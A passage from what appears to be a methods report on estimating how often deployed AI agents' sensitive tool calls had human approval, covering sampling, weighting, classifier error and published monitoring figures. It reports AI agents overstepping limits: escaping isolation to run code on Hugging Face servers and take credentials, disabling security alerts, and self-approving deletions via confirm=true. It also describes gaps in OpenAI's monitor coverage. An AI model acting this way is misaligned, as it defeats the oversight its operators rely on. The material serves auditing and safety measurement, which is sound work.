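The correlation is usually unknown before the first sample, but the cluster bootstrap doesn't require an estimate of it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written reviews of scientific papers, used this method because it had many pairs of review comments on each paper. The researchers drew 82 papers at random from their 82, allowing repeats, and recalculated the result. They did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The company could do the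 same with its 60 runs. But the bootstrap fails when every sampled call has an approval, because every redraw then gives 100%. Simple formulas that allow for clusters aren't a safe substitute in small samples either. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* finds that CLT-based intervals failed in small samples both with and without an allowance for clusters.

A better design is to draw 600 runs and read one randomly chosen sensitive call in each. Reviewers can still look at the surrounding steps when needed, and the sample gives nearly as much information as 600 independent calls. If the runs contain different numbers of sensitive calls, the calls need weights, because once its run is drawn, a call in a run with 40 sensitive calls has a one-in-40 chance of being read, compared with one in two for a call in a run with two.

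### Head sampling, tail sampling and weights

So far the reviewers have had a complete archive. Many logging systems discard some records first, by one of two methods.

OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* distinguishes head sampling from tail sampling. Head sampling decides whether to keep a run as early as possible, usually when the run starts, so the decision can't depend on what the run does later. Tail sampling waits until all or most of the spans have arrived and can use what happened in the run. It needs more memory because the system has to hold every run until it decides whether to keep it.

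Head sampling at a single rate for all runs doesn't bias the approval rate, but it can leave very few calls to read. Dapper's historical rate of one trace in 1,024 would keep about 20 of the company's 20,000 sensitive calls. *Powering Accurate Aggregate Analysis with Representative Distributed Tracing* (Karimipour, 2022) reports that Dapper then sampled those traces again and kept about a tenth, which would leave the company with about two. Current open-source systems trace about 1% of requests by default, and some performance-sensitive applications trace as few as 0.001%.

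Most companies with agents don't need to sample their records. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at about 1,000 traces per second or more, and avoiding it at tens of small traces per second or fewer. A company whose agents make two million calls a month averages less than one call per second.

Tail sampling usually biases the rate because it is designed to keep unusual runs. One of OpenTelemetry's example tail rules is to keep every run that contains an error. Suppose 4,000 of the company's sensitive calls were in runs that ended in an error and 16,000 were in other runs. The system keeps all the runs with errors and 5% of the rest.

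| | Sensitive calls | Approved | Kept | Approved among kept | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with an error | 4,000 | 2,800 (70%) | 4,000 | 2,800 | 1 |
| Other runs | 16,000 | 15,200 (95%) | 800 | 760 | 20 |
| All | 20,000 | 18,000 (90%) | 4,800 | 3,560 | |

The plain rate among the kept calls is 3,560 ÷ 4,800, or 74%, although the true rate is 90%. Collecting more data under the same rule would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

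Weights correct the bias that arises when some records are more likely to be sampled than others. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave the general method, which weights each sampled record by the inverse of its inclusion probability. *Unequal probability sampling* gives the estimate of a total as the sum of y/π over the sampled records, where y is 1 for an approved call and 0 for any other, and π is the record's inclusion probability. A call with a 5% chance of inclusion has a weight of 20, so it represents itself and 19 similar calls.

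The estimated number of approved calls is therefore 2,800 × 1 + 760 × 20 = 18,000. The estimated number of sensitive calls is 4,000 × 1 + 800 × 20 = 20,000. Dividing the first by the second gives an estimated approval rate of 90%. Both totals are unbiased, but their ratio has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows and is negligible at this size.

The bias can also make the company look better than it should. Many systems keep slow runs because engineers are interested in them, but a run may be slow because it waited an hour for a finance manager's approval. Keeping all slow runs would over-represent calls with human approval, and the unweighted approval rate would be too high.

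Weighting requires a known, nonzero inclusion probability for every record. Ertl (2021), in *Estimation from Partially Sampled Distributed Traces*, excludes sampling rates of zero because nobody can make an unbiased estimate of something the sample never contains. If the system drops every run shorter than a second, weighting cannot correct for the missing runs, nor can it correct for actions that left no record.

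When records pass through several stages of sampling, a record's inclusion probability is the product of its sampling probabilities at each stage. *Uncertainty in Aggregate Metrics from Sampled Distributed Traces* (Coehlo, Merchant and Stokely, 2012) describes an example from Dapper, Google's tracing system. Dapper's developers could raise the sampling probability for some services, and an overloaded storage system could later reduce it. Each returned record came with the combined probability, so an analyst could weight it correctly.

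Even random sampling can produce a misleading archive if the probability of selecting each record isn't stored. Karimipour applied ordinary random sampling to a test application with several entry points and found that one service's response times in the sample differed substantially from the real ones, because requests that entered by different routes had different chances of selection. Recording those probabilities at the time of sampling let Karimipour reduce or remove the bias. An agent platform can easily have the same problem, for instance if it keeps 10% of the runs that people start in a chat window and 1% of those that a schedule starts overnight, when nobody is watching. An unweighted rate would then mostly describe the supervised runs.

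OpenTelemetry's *TraceState*, a specification still in development, attaches a threshold to each sampled span, from which an analyst can calculate the sampling probability and its inverse, the "adjusted count". Any component that samples with an unknown probability must erase the threshold, so a reviewer should check how many records lack a threshold before using weights.

Large weights also make estimates jump. At a sampling rate of one in 1,024, a single record more or less changes the estimated total by 1,024. Coehlo and colleagues show two sets of stored data whose estimated number of disk accesses rose in a day, one about 65-fold and the other about 300-fold. Only the 65-fold rise was statistically significant. To test significance, they had to calculate the probability that any two records would both enter the sample, because records from the same trace aren't sampled independently.

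### When calls and approvals lose each other

Estimating an approval rate requires two records for each approved call, one of the call and one of its approval. These records often come from different systems, and if each system samples on its own, the samples rarely keep both.

Suppose the company's harness keeps a random 10% of calls and its approval system independently keeps a random 10% of approvals. The harness keeps about 2,000 of the 20,000 sensitive calls, about 1,800 of which were approved. But the approval system keeps only about 180 of those approvals, so the other 1,620 approved calls look unapproved. The company would report an approval rate of about 9% when the true rate is 90%.

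Ertl describes the same problem in ordinary software. An engineer wants to count the traces that called service A but not service B. If sampling drops only the record of B from a trace that called both services, the trace looks like one that never called B, and the engineer wrongly counts it.

Both systems can base their decisions on an identifier that both records contain, such as the run number. Each system uses the same formula, called a hash function, to turn the run number into a number between 0 and 1, and keeps the record if the result is below 0.1. The function spreads results evenly and always gives the same result for the same run, so the systems keep or discard the same runs without communicating. OpenTelemetry directly uses the last seven bytes of the trace identifier, which are random.

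The two sampling rates don't have to be equal. If calls are sampled at 10% and approvals at 20%, every sampled call still has its approval, because any run number below 0.1 is also below 0.2. If approvals are sampled at only 5%, half the approved calls in the sample will look unapproved, so the reviewer should discard the calls whose run number is 0.05 or more.

A shared run number doesn't link a standing permission to the calls it covers. A permission given in the spring belongs to a different run from the payment it covers in November, so sampling by run would probably discard it. The easiest policy is to keep every approval and standing permission and to sample only the calls, if anything. Even at this company, that would mean keeping at most about 18,000 approval records a month.

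If calls and approvals have already been sampled independently, the reviewer can still estimate roughly how many calls were approved. When each is sampled at 10%, a call and its approval are both kept with a probability of 1%, so each pair in the sample has a weight of 100, and 180 pairs give the correct total of 18,000. But the 95% interval for the approval rate is about 78% to 103%, compared with 88.6% to 91.2% for 2,000 calls sampled with their approvals attached. And no calculation can identify which of the calls with no approval in the sample really lacked one.

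The default settings matter because, as with Claude Code, the approval may be in the logs while the run is in the traces. According to OpenTelemetry's *Logs SDK*, the software keeps log records by default even if it drops their trace. A reviewer who starts from the sampled traces will therefore find the approvals in the logs, but one who starts from the approvals will find most of the traces missing. A setting called `trace_based`, also still in development, drops logs whose trace was not sampled, and Microsoft offers a similar option for its .NET software. This keeps approvals and traces together, but it also deletes the approvals for every unsampled run, which would be a poor choice for a company that needs to keep its approvals as evidence.

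### Correcting a classifier's errors

If managers approve payments by writing "fine, go ahead" in a chat, a person or a program has to read the message and recognise it as an approval. Companies increasingly use an AI model for this, but the model makes mistakes that don't cancel out.

Two numbers describe the mistakes. Sensitivity is the share of truly approved calls that the classifier marks as approved. Specificity is the share of truly unapproved calls that it marks as unapproved. If θ is the true approval rate, the share that the classifier marks as approved is

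observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

The first part is the approved calls that it recognised, and the second is the unapproved calls that it mistook for approved ones. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this equation for θ, which gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

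Suppose a classifier marks 80% of another firm's sensitive calls as approved. Its sensitivity is 0.98 but its specificity is 0.70, perhaps because it counts a manager's "let me look at this" as approval. The corrected rate is (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.98 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.50 ÷ 0.68, or 73.5%. As a check, about 735 of every 1,000 calls would have an approval, and the classifier would correctly mark 721 of them as approved. It would also wrongly mark 79 of the other 265, giving the observed total of 800.

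The two error rates have to be estimated from a sample of calls that people have labelled by hand. If the specificity of 0.70 comes from 50 unapproved calls, of which the classifier got 35 right, its 95% interval is about 0.56 to 0.81. Putting the ends of that interval into the formula gives approval rates of 67% and 77%. This uncertainty remains even if the classifier labels all 20,000 calls. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides an interval for the approval rate that accounts for this uncertainty, and a way of building the hand-labelled set that makes the interval narrower.

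The correction's divisor, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect classifier and 0 for one that guesses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that when the divisor is small, the correction becomes unstable and the interval can widen sharply. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, the sensitivity was 61 of 70 and the specificity 91 of 94 on 164 pairs labelled by people, so the divisor was fairly high, at 0.84. Even so, the researchers had to set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate was below 3.2%, because false alarms alone could account for a rate that low.

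The rate reported by a classifier that misses most problems is much harder to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that looked for defects in the work of transaction agents in commercial use. The judge caught about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. If such a judge reports defects in 10% of cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 29% to 56%. The paper offers this range only as an illustration, because it measured the judge's sensitivity per kind of defect and not per turn of a conversation. In part of the data the judge flagged nothing, and no formula can estimate a defect rate from that result.

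The correction also assumes that the error rates are the same everywhere. A classifier tested on English chat messages may do worse on German ones. A firm can guard against this by hand-labelling a random sample of the same month's calls and using PPI++, a method that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the Rogan–Gladen correction. In its simplest form, PPI++ takes the rate that people found in the labelled calls and adds the difference between the classifier's rate in the full set and its rate in the labelled calls. If people find that 74% of the labelled calls were approved, and the classifier finds 81% in those calls and 80% in the full set, the estimate is 74 + (80 − 81) = 73%. The full method scales the difference by a factor chosen to reduce the variance. PPI++ needs new labels each time, whereas a firm can in principle reuse measured error rates for as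 long as the classifier behaves the same way.

### No exceptions in the sample

Suppose that after a reform the reviewers draw 300 sensitive calls at random and every one has its approval. The true exception rate may still be above 0%. If 1% of all sensitive calls lacked approval, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So the reviewers can exclude exception rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. In a month with 20,000 sensitive calls, up to about 200 could still lack approval.

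By this shortcut, known as the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the exception rate is about 3/n after zero exceptions in n independent random draws. It comes from solving (1 − rate)ⁿ = 0.05, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side, while the two-sided Wilson interval splits it, so the Wilson upper limit for the same sample is a little higher, at about 1.3%.

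The rule must be adjusted when calls are correlated or the check fails to catch every missing approval. If the 300 calls came from 30 whole runs with the earlier correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent calls, and the limit rises to roughly 5.5%. If a classifier that catches only one missing approval in five checked the calls, 300 clean results are equivalent to about 60 from a perfect check, and the limit is about 5%, assuming that the reviewers know the classifier's sensitivity.

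The rule also shows how hard it is to check the list of sensitive calls. Suppose the reviewers draw 300 of the 1,980,000 calls that the filter classed as harmless and find no sensitive ones. The upper limit on the share of sensitive calls is again 1%, but 1% of 1,980,000 is 19,800 calls, almost as many as are on the list. To lower that limit to 200 calls, the reviewers would have to read about 29,700 calls and find no sensitive ones. They could read fewer by stratifying the sample, taking many calls from tools like the shell, where omissions are likely, and few from the calendar.

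A sample usually misses very rare violations. If 5 of the 20,000 calls lacked approval, a random sample of 600 would have a 97% chance of missing any given one and about an 86% chance of missing all five (0.97⁵). To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the reviewers would have to read about 9,000 calls. A firm that can't accept a single unapproved payment needs software that compares every payment with the approvals.

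*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) uses the same arithmetic to calculate how many random audits it takes to find at least one failure. In each audit, auditors ask AI researchers to explain work that AI did for them. The first three rows below come from the paper, and the last two extend the calculation to rarer failures.

| Failure rate | 50% chance of finding one | 90% chance | 99% chance |
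|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

The sample size needed to find at least one failure is n = ln(1 − chance of finding one) ÷ ln(1 − failure rate), rounded up. The formula assumes random selection and independent failures. A small sample is quite likely to reveal that a control has broken down, but it is very weak evidence that a control never fails. Auditors therefore decide in advance what failure rate they can tolerate.

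### Looking where violations are likely

An experienced reviewer choosing which calls to check would look at payments made at three in the morning, new suppliers, amounts just under the threshold and sessions where someone had turned the prompts off. She would find more violations per hour this way than by checking a random sample, so it is a better use of her time for preventing harm. Bodkin and colleagues similarly say of their audits that risk cues become important for finding failures early when failures are rare.

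But her results don't give a rate. If she reads 100 suspicious calls and finds that 48 lacked approval, that 48% doesn't estimate the exception rate among all sensitive calls. She can't weight her findings to correct for this, because nobody knows how likely each call was to attract her attention. Her results show only that at least 48 of the 20,000 calls lacked approval. If she finds no exceptions, the rule of three doesn't apply, although a skilled search that finds none is somewhat reassuring.

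The company can get most of the benefit of both methods by writing the suspicions down as a rule. Suppose the rule flags 1,000 of the 20,000 sensitive calls. The reviewers treat the flagged calls as a separate stratum and split the same budget of 600 calls between flagged and unflagged calls, sampling the flagged ones at a higher rate.

| | Sensitive calls | Drawn at random | Without approval | Weight | Estimated total without approval |
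|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as risky | 1,000 | 200 | 96 | 5 | 480 |
| Not flagged | 19,000 | 400 | 32 | 47.5 | 1,520 |
| All | 20,000 | 600 | 128 | | 2,000 |

The estimated exception rate is 2,000 ÷ 20,000, or 10%, which is correct. Without the weights, the reviewers would have reported 21%. They found 128 violations to follow up, while a simple random sample of 600 would have turned up about 60. The margin of error is ±2.5 points, compared with ±2.4 for the simple random sample, so the estimate is almost as precise.

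Reviewing the 400 unflagged calls shows how many violations the rule misses. Only 8% of them are violations, but unflagged calls account for three-quarters of all violations in the month. Including them also keeps the figures comparable over time. If reviewers read only flagged calls and improve the rule each quarter, the share of violations among the calls they read will rise even if the agents' behaviour stays the same. For this reason, Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing some audits at random, or by stratified sampling across an organisation's units.

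## Observation of deployed agents: what AI companies have measured and published

Companies that supply AI models can study far more tool calls than any single customer can. Anthropic has labelled a random sample of nearly a million calls from its customers' agents, and OpenAI has AI models review almost all the work of its own coding agents. Neither company has published an approval rate for sensitive calls, though their figures are easy to mistake for one. The figures therefore don't give an organisation a benchmark for its own approval rate, or evidence that people generally supervise agents like its own.

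### A million tool calls from Anthropic's customers

Part of Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026. The calls came from Anthropic's public API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to its models. Claude, Anthropic's model, labelled each call based on its context, including the conversation so far and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the agent). Claude could also answer "not inferable".

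| Result | What it counts | How it differs from the three measures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | Calls from agents that appear to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | The check rate needs a record that a check ran on this call |
| 73% | Calls where a person appears to be in the loop in some way | The approval rate needs a decision to let this call proceed |
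| 0.8% | Calls that appear irreversible, such as an email to a customer | The sensitive share depends on the organisation's policy, which may cover reversible calls too |

The 80% figure describes the agents that made the calls, so an agent with restricted permissions counts as having a safeguard whether or not any rule ran before a given call. In a footnote, Anthropic calls the 80% an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, but it includes agents whose only safeguard is software, so the 73% figure is better to quote for human involvement.

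Being "in the loop" also covers much more than approving actions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes an agent whose user had told it not to send Slack messages. The agent applied this to monitoring notifications too and disabled security alerts. The user was involved in that run, but the instruction about Slack was not approval to turn off the alerts.

A tool call can be sensitive even if it is reversible. In Anthropic's study, Claude scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and the researchers averaged the scores within groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, among the highest in the study. Claude may well have labelled many of these calls reversible, because looking up a record changes nothing, but most policies would treat them as sensitive. Autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged only 2.2, even though it moves money. A hospital or a trading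 firm could therefore have a share of sensitive calls far above 0.8%.

Human involvement was also lower on harder tasks. Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. It can't test the second explanation on the API because it can't measure how long each API user has worked with agents.

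A change in the mix of tasks can therefore change the overall rate by itself. If half of a firm's calls were on simple tasks and half on complex ones, Anthropic's two rates would give 77% human involvement. If the complex share rose to 80%, the figure would fall to 71%, even if supervision of each kind of task stayed the same. A firm that tracks its rate from quarter to quarter should compare similar tasks.

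### What a single call leaves out

Anthropic cannot reliably join separate API requests into one run. Claude can see some of what came before a call in the conversation history, but not what came after it or what other parts of the same system were doing. Some problems are visible only across several calls. In comments to NIST, the US standards agency, Anthropic (2026) gives the example of an agent that is barred from the personnel system but works out employees' salaries from budget documents, offer letters and public information. The agent has permission to read all of these sources, so a reviewer who saw one call at a time would find nothing wrong.

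Anthropic also can't see much of what happens after the model requests a tool call through the API. The request goes back to the customer's harness, which determines whether to run it. In the wholesaler's case, the finance manager would see and approve the payment at this point, in a system Anthropic can't access. Unless the system prompt or a later message mentioned the manager, the payment would look unsupervised.

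Anthropic's figures for human involvement may not be the upper bound it describes. When its researchers checked the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation can contain a message from a person because the agent is moderating or analysing it. These errors make the figures too high as a measure of the involvement visible in the context, but people who review calls downstream would raise the true figure, and the study can't show by how much.

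Tests can look like real use, too. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades its models order reach a market, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were evaluations. This matters most for the rarest and most alarming tool calls, because people who test agents create such situations. If those tests usually run without a person involved, they would make real irreversible actions look less supervised than they are. An organisation can avoid this problem in its own records by tagging test runs when they start.

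Agents that make many calls dominate this sample, as they do any random sample of calls, and software engineering accounts for nearly half of it. The overall figure of 73% human involvement could mean about 90% in software and 56% elsewhere, or the reverse. It is a poor guide to how closely firms supervise agents that pay invoices, because sales, finance and e-commerce each account for no more than a few per cent of the calls.

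### The rate for irreversible calls

Suppose a customer asks how often a person was involved in the irreversible actions. The 73% looks like an answer, but it is a rate for all calls, and hardly any of them were irreversible. If the sample is rounded to a million calls, 8,000 were irreversible and 270,000 had no apparent human involvement. Those totals fit both of these invented extremes:

| | Irreversible, with a person | Irreversible, without a person | Reversible, with a person | Reversible, without a person |
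|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every irreversible call supervised | 8,000 | 0 | 722,000 | 270,000 |
| No irreversible call supervised | 0 | 8,000 | 730,000 | 262,000 |

In both rows, a person is involved in 730,000 calls and 8,000 calls are irreversible. A person is involved in all of the irreversible calls in the first row and none of them in the second.

The lowest rate that the totals allow is

1 − (share of all calls without a person ÷ share of calls that are irreversible),

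or zero if the result is negative. Here it is 1 − 27 ÷ 0.8, which is far below zero, so the totals set no lower limit at all. If 99.6% of all calls had a person involved, the formula would give 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.8, so at least half of the irreversible calls would have had one. Human involvement across all calls would have to exceed 99.2% before the totals could even rule out a rate of zero.

No one has published a count of the calls that have both labels. The sample has about 8,000 irreversible calls, so the rate among them would have a sampling margin of only about one percentage point. Without that count, it would be a mistake to assume either that people supervise the dangerous actions most closely or that agents take them unsupervised.

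Organisations can create the same problem in their own reports. In the invented company with 2,000,000 calls a month, 20,000 calls were sensitive. Suppose its policy requires approval for those calls and nothing for the rest. The company could truthfully report that 99% of its agents' calls met the policy even if none of the sensitive ones had an approval. Anyone who receives such a figure should ask for the rate among sensitive calls alone.

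### Labelling error and sampling error

For a simple random sample of 998,481 calls, the 95% margin of sampling error on the 0.8% is about 0.02 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.008 × 0.992 ÷ 998,481)).

Mistakes in the labels could change the figure much more. Suppose Claude labelled every irreversible call correctly but also labelled 0.5% of the reversible ones as irreversible. Of the 8,000 calls it flagged, about 3,000 would then be irreversible and about 5,000 would be false alarms, so the true share of irreversible calls would be 0.3%. Such a low error rate has this large an effect because reversible calls outnumber irreversible ones by more than a hundred to one.

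Claude could also have missed irreversible calls. If it missed half of them and raised no false alarms, the true share would be 1.6%. Both error rates are invented, but they give a range of 0.3% to 1.6%, which is dozens of times wider than the sampling interval.

Irreversibility is also hard to judge from a conversation. Deleting a folder is reversible if the firm has a backup, but the agent's context may not mention one. In its comments to NIST, Anthropic similarly says that whether an action is consequential often depends on context the model doesn't have. Anthropic was discussing models that flag risky actions before taking them, but a model that labels tool calls afterwards has the same difficulty.

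False alarms would also distort the rate of human involvement in irreversible calls. Suppose that, of the 8,000 flagged calls, people were involved in 40% of the 3,000 that were truly irreversible and in 73% of the 5,000 false alarms. The rate among all flagged calls would be about 61%, which would make the irreversible calls look much better supervised than they were.

The human involvement labels also contain errors. If one in ten of the calls that Claude placed in the 73% had no person involved, the figure would fall to about 66%. The errors could also explain part of the gap between simple and complex tasks, if the messages that agents only moderate or analyse mostly belong to simple tasks. Anthropic's post gives the direction of the error but not its size, which is needed for the classifier correction formula. The post refers readers to an appendix for the prompts and validation details.

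For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers couldn't read the underlying customer data, so they validated the labels on internal data where possible. An organisation examining its own agents can usually read the calls. If it drew 300 of the 8,000 flagged calls at random and found that 113 were truly irreversible, it could estimate that about 3,000 of the flagged calls were. Reading the sample would take a few days and remove most of the uncertainty about false alarms. Finding the irreversible calls that the model missed would take far more work, because they are scattered among nearly a million others.

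### Other published figures

Few companies or public bodies have published figures on approvals or sensitive calls, and the closest figures usually measure something else. In Anthropic's study, 11% of the stops that Claude Code made by itself were to get approval or confirmation before acting. This is a share of stops, so it doesn't show how many actions needed approval or how many received it. The study's figures on automatic approval and interruptions describe sessions and turns, without separating out sensitive calls.

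*AI Agent Autonomy*, by the software analytics vendor Jellyfish, divides Claude Code sessions into turns, the work between one human input and the next, and estimates the percentage of time a person was involved in each turn. It classes 30% or less as low supervision. Among the longest 0.1% of turns, 83% had low supervision, compared with 9% of turns below the 90th percentile of length.

Much of that difference could be due to turn length, since two minutes of human activity is 40% of a five-minute turn but only about 2% of a 90-minute one. Some long turns also consist mostly of waiting. Jellyfish found one agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. If a manager took ten seconds to approve each of five payments in a 90-minute run, the run would have an approval rate of 100% and still count as low supervision.

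*How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied 177,000 published tools that agents can use through MCP. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tool use that involved "action" tools, which let an agent make changes directly, rose from 27% to 65%. This is consistent with Anthropic's 0.8%, because people can usually undo actions such as editing a file. The study measured use by downloads, which don't show whether agents later called the tools.

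The trend still matters for anyone who samples records, because general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer drove the growth. As with the shell, a reviewer can learn almost nothing about what the agent did from the name of such a tool, so a list of sensitive tools will become less useful as agents rely more on general-purpose ones.

### OpenAI's review of its own agents

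OpenAI had a model, GPT-5.4 Thinking at the time, review nearly every run of its internal coding agents instead of labelling a sample. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered a moderate alert, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation triggered the highest level. According to OpenAI, the system did not cover less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from bespoke or local set-ups.

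Reviewing nearly every run leaves almost no sampling error, but small gaps in coverage can still matter when the events are rare. If 20 million runs produced 1,000 alerts, a 0.1% gap could contain 20,000 runs, twenty times as many as triggered an alert. The unreviewed runs also weren't a random selection, because they used bespoke set-ups, which may well differ from the standard one in what the agent can reach.

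The number of alerts also depends on what the monitor can detect. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This is some evidence that the monitor works, but only on problems that somebody noticed. If employees had reported 30 problems, the rule of three would give a 95% upper limit of about 10% on the share of such problems that the monitor misses. It would give no limit for problems that employees don't notice. OpenAI says that monitors may miss misbehaviour and that findings from its researchers' work may not apply elsewhere. The alerts are for suspected misbehaviour, so they don't show how many sensitive calls had the required approval.

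The 0.1% gap applied only to internal coding traffic, which doesn't include tests of hacking ability. In July 2026, agents running a research model escaped the controls that should have isolated them from the internet, ran code on dozens of servers belonging to the AI company Hugging Face and obtained credentials there. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report on the monitoring update OpenAI published in October, the incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations where these monitors weren't running.

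OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that it covers most internal and external deployment settings. The coverage looks different for each activity:

| Activity | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Internal coding traffic, March 2026 | More than 99.9% |
| The internal cybersecurity evaluations where the July incident began | None |
| Evaluations and reinforcement learning runs of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, October 2026 | All |
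| Internal deployments that use tools, November 2026 | All |
| Customers' API use of models above OpenAI's critical cybersecurity threshold, October 2026 | Requests with tools through the Responses API, but not through the older Chat Completions interface |

The evaluation group METR tested OpenAI's AI monitoring system with Redwood Research in 2026 and found gaps in its coverage, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

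"Covered" traffic can also receive different amounts of scrutiny. In the system that Diario TI describes, lightweight classifiers first check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. A second model then reads the cases they flag, plus a random 5% of the remaining traffic to allow an estimate of what the classifiers miss. Most covered traffic may therefore be checked only by the classifiers.

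Human attention also varies by type of traffic. Only alerts from the most advanced training runs can wake someone at night. Alerts for most other traffic are limited to working hours, and alerts for internal traffic from the coding agent Codex are switched off, even though the monitors cover all of that traffic. The October update also gives no numerical detection rates, so outsiders can't use the number of alerts to estimate how often OpenAI's agents misbehave.

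An organisation that reports coverage should therefore name the activities it counted and explain how it reviewed each one. The wholesaler might have records for 99.9% of the runs its finance department starts. If its developers also test new versions of the agent on the live payment system, that figure does not cover the payments those tests send, and the firm would have to look for them on its bank statement.

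## Recounts of recorded runs: how the definition of an approval changes the figure

Anyone can count approvals in the agent runs that researchers have published, though outsiders can't recount the AI companies' figures. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed such runs through software that checks rules about the order of events. They found almost no approvals in three collections of runs and many in a fourth, mainly because the fourth was the only one in which the user regularly had a chance to approve anything.

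All four are test collections, not workplace logs. AgentDojo tests whether instructions planted in emails or web pages can hijack an agent. *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but do damage together. R-Judge contains agent records labelled for safe and unsafe behaviour. In *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), an agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop, and a language model plays each customer. These collections show how a count of approvals can go wrong, but they can't show how often a finance manager approves a payment.

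### One rule and two runs

The basic rule that Kekatos and colleagues checked is that a destructive action, such as deleting a file, requires an earlier approval. As a formula:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

Here □ means "at every point in the record", ∀a means "for every action a", → means "if … then", and ◆ means "at some earlier point". Four more rules of the same form cover switching off a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or a setting.

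STAC chain 395 satisfies the rule. The agent searched a database, read an entry, called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` and then called `delete`. The software ignores the two read-only steps and treats the other two as an approval followed by a destructive action. It reports a violation in chain 0 because the log contains an export but no approval.

Chain 395 passes rather easily, though, because the software recognises approvals by words in the tool's name, such as "confirm", "verify" or "grant". The agent itself called `confirm_for_deletion`, and one can't tell from the name whether a person answered. For these basic rules the software also drops the arguments and keeps only the chain's number, so one approval clears every later action in the chain. If the agent had then sent money abroad, the software would not have flagged the transfer.

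The same problem occurs in real software. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate from the code of tools that agents reach through MCP that about 9% of destructive tools have a confirmation step the model can complete by itself, for example by adding `confirm=true` to the call. When they gave agents a simple deletion task, the model set this flag itself in all five harnesses that let the call through. A log of those runs would contain the word "confirm" even though no person had confirmed the deletion. Zhao also notes that the agent under control often records its own approvals, so a reviewer needs to know who or what wrote a record before counting it.

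### The census

| Collection | Records | Approval by tool name | User's permission before the action | User messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (GPT-4o runs only) | 6,899 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| STAC | 483 | 6 (1.2%) | 3 (0.6%) | 2.6 |
| R-Judge | 571 | 2 (0.4%) | Not counted | Not counted |
| τ-bench | 1,980 | 0 | 1,039 (52.5%) | 7.1 |

Every AgentDojo run has exactly one user message, which states the task, and the agent then works alone. An approval is an answer to a proposed action, so nobody could have given one, and a better search of the logs would not find any.

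Without approvals, every risky action breaks the rule, including those the user asked for, so the rule can't distinguish good runs from bad ones. The software flagged 29.3% of AgentDojo's 123 ordinary runs, in which nobody was attacking the agent, because ordinary work also involves sending emails and moving money. A firm whose log has no approval records would likewise get a list of its sensitive calls, all labeled as violations.

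In τ-bench, the agent has a written policy that requires the customer's confirmation. Its successor, *τ²-Bench* (2025), words the airline's version as "list the action details and obtain explicit user confirmation (yes)". A search of the tool names found no approvals here either, because customers gave them in the conversation. Kekatos and colleagues searched the customers' messages instead and found that the customer gave permission before the change in 1,039 runs. Each time, the customer was replying to an agent message that contained no tool call, which is consistent with the customer answering a proposal.

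The 52.5% is still not an approval rate, because some of the 1,980 runs changed nothing and needed no approval. About 88.7% of the runs (1,756) contain a change, and 1,039 is 59% of those. Even 59% is a rate per run, so a customer who agreed to one of three changes counts the same as one who agreed to all three. The other 41% probably include both runs where the agent made changes without asking and runs where the customer gave permission in words the search didn't recognise.

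The customers are simulated, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of this kind.

### What a missing approval can mean

A sensitive call with no approval in the record has three possible explanations, and a reviewer shouldn't count them all the same way.

| Explanation | Typical evidence | Result for the call |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody approved it, although somebody could have | A prompt with no answer, or a refusal, and the call ran anyway | Policy not met |
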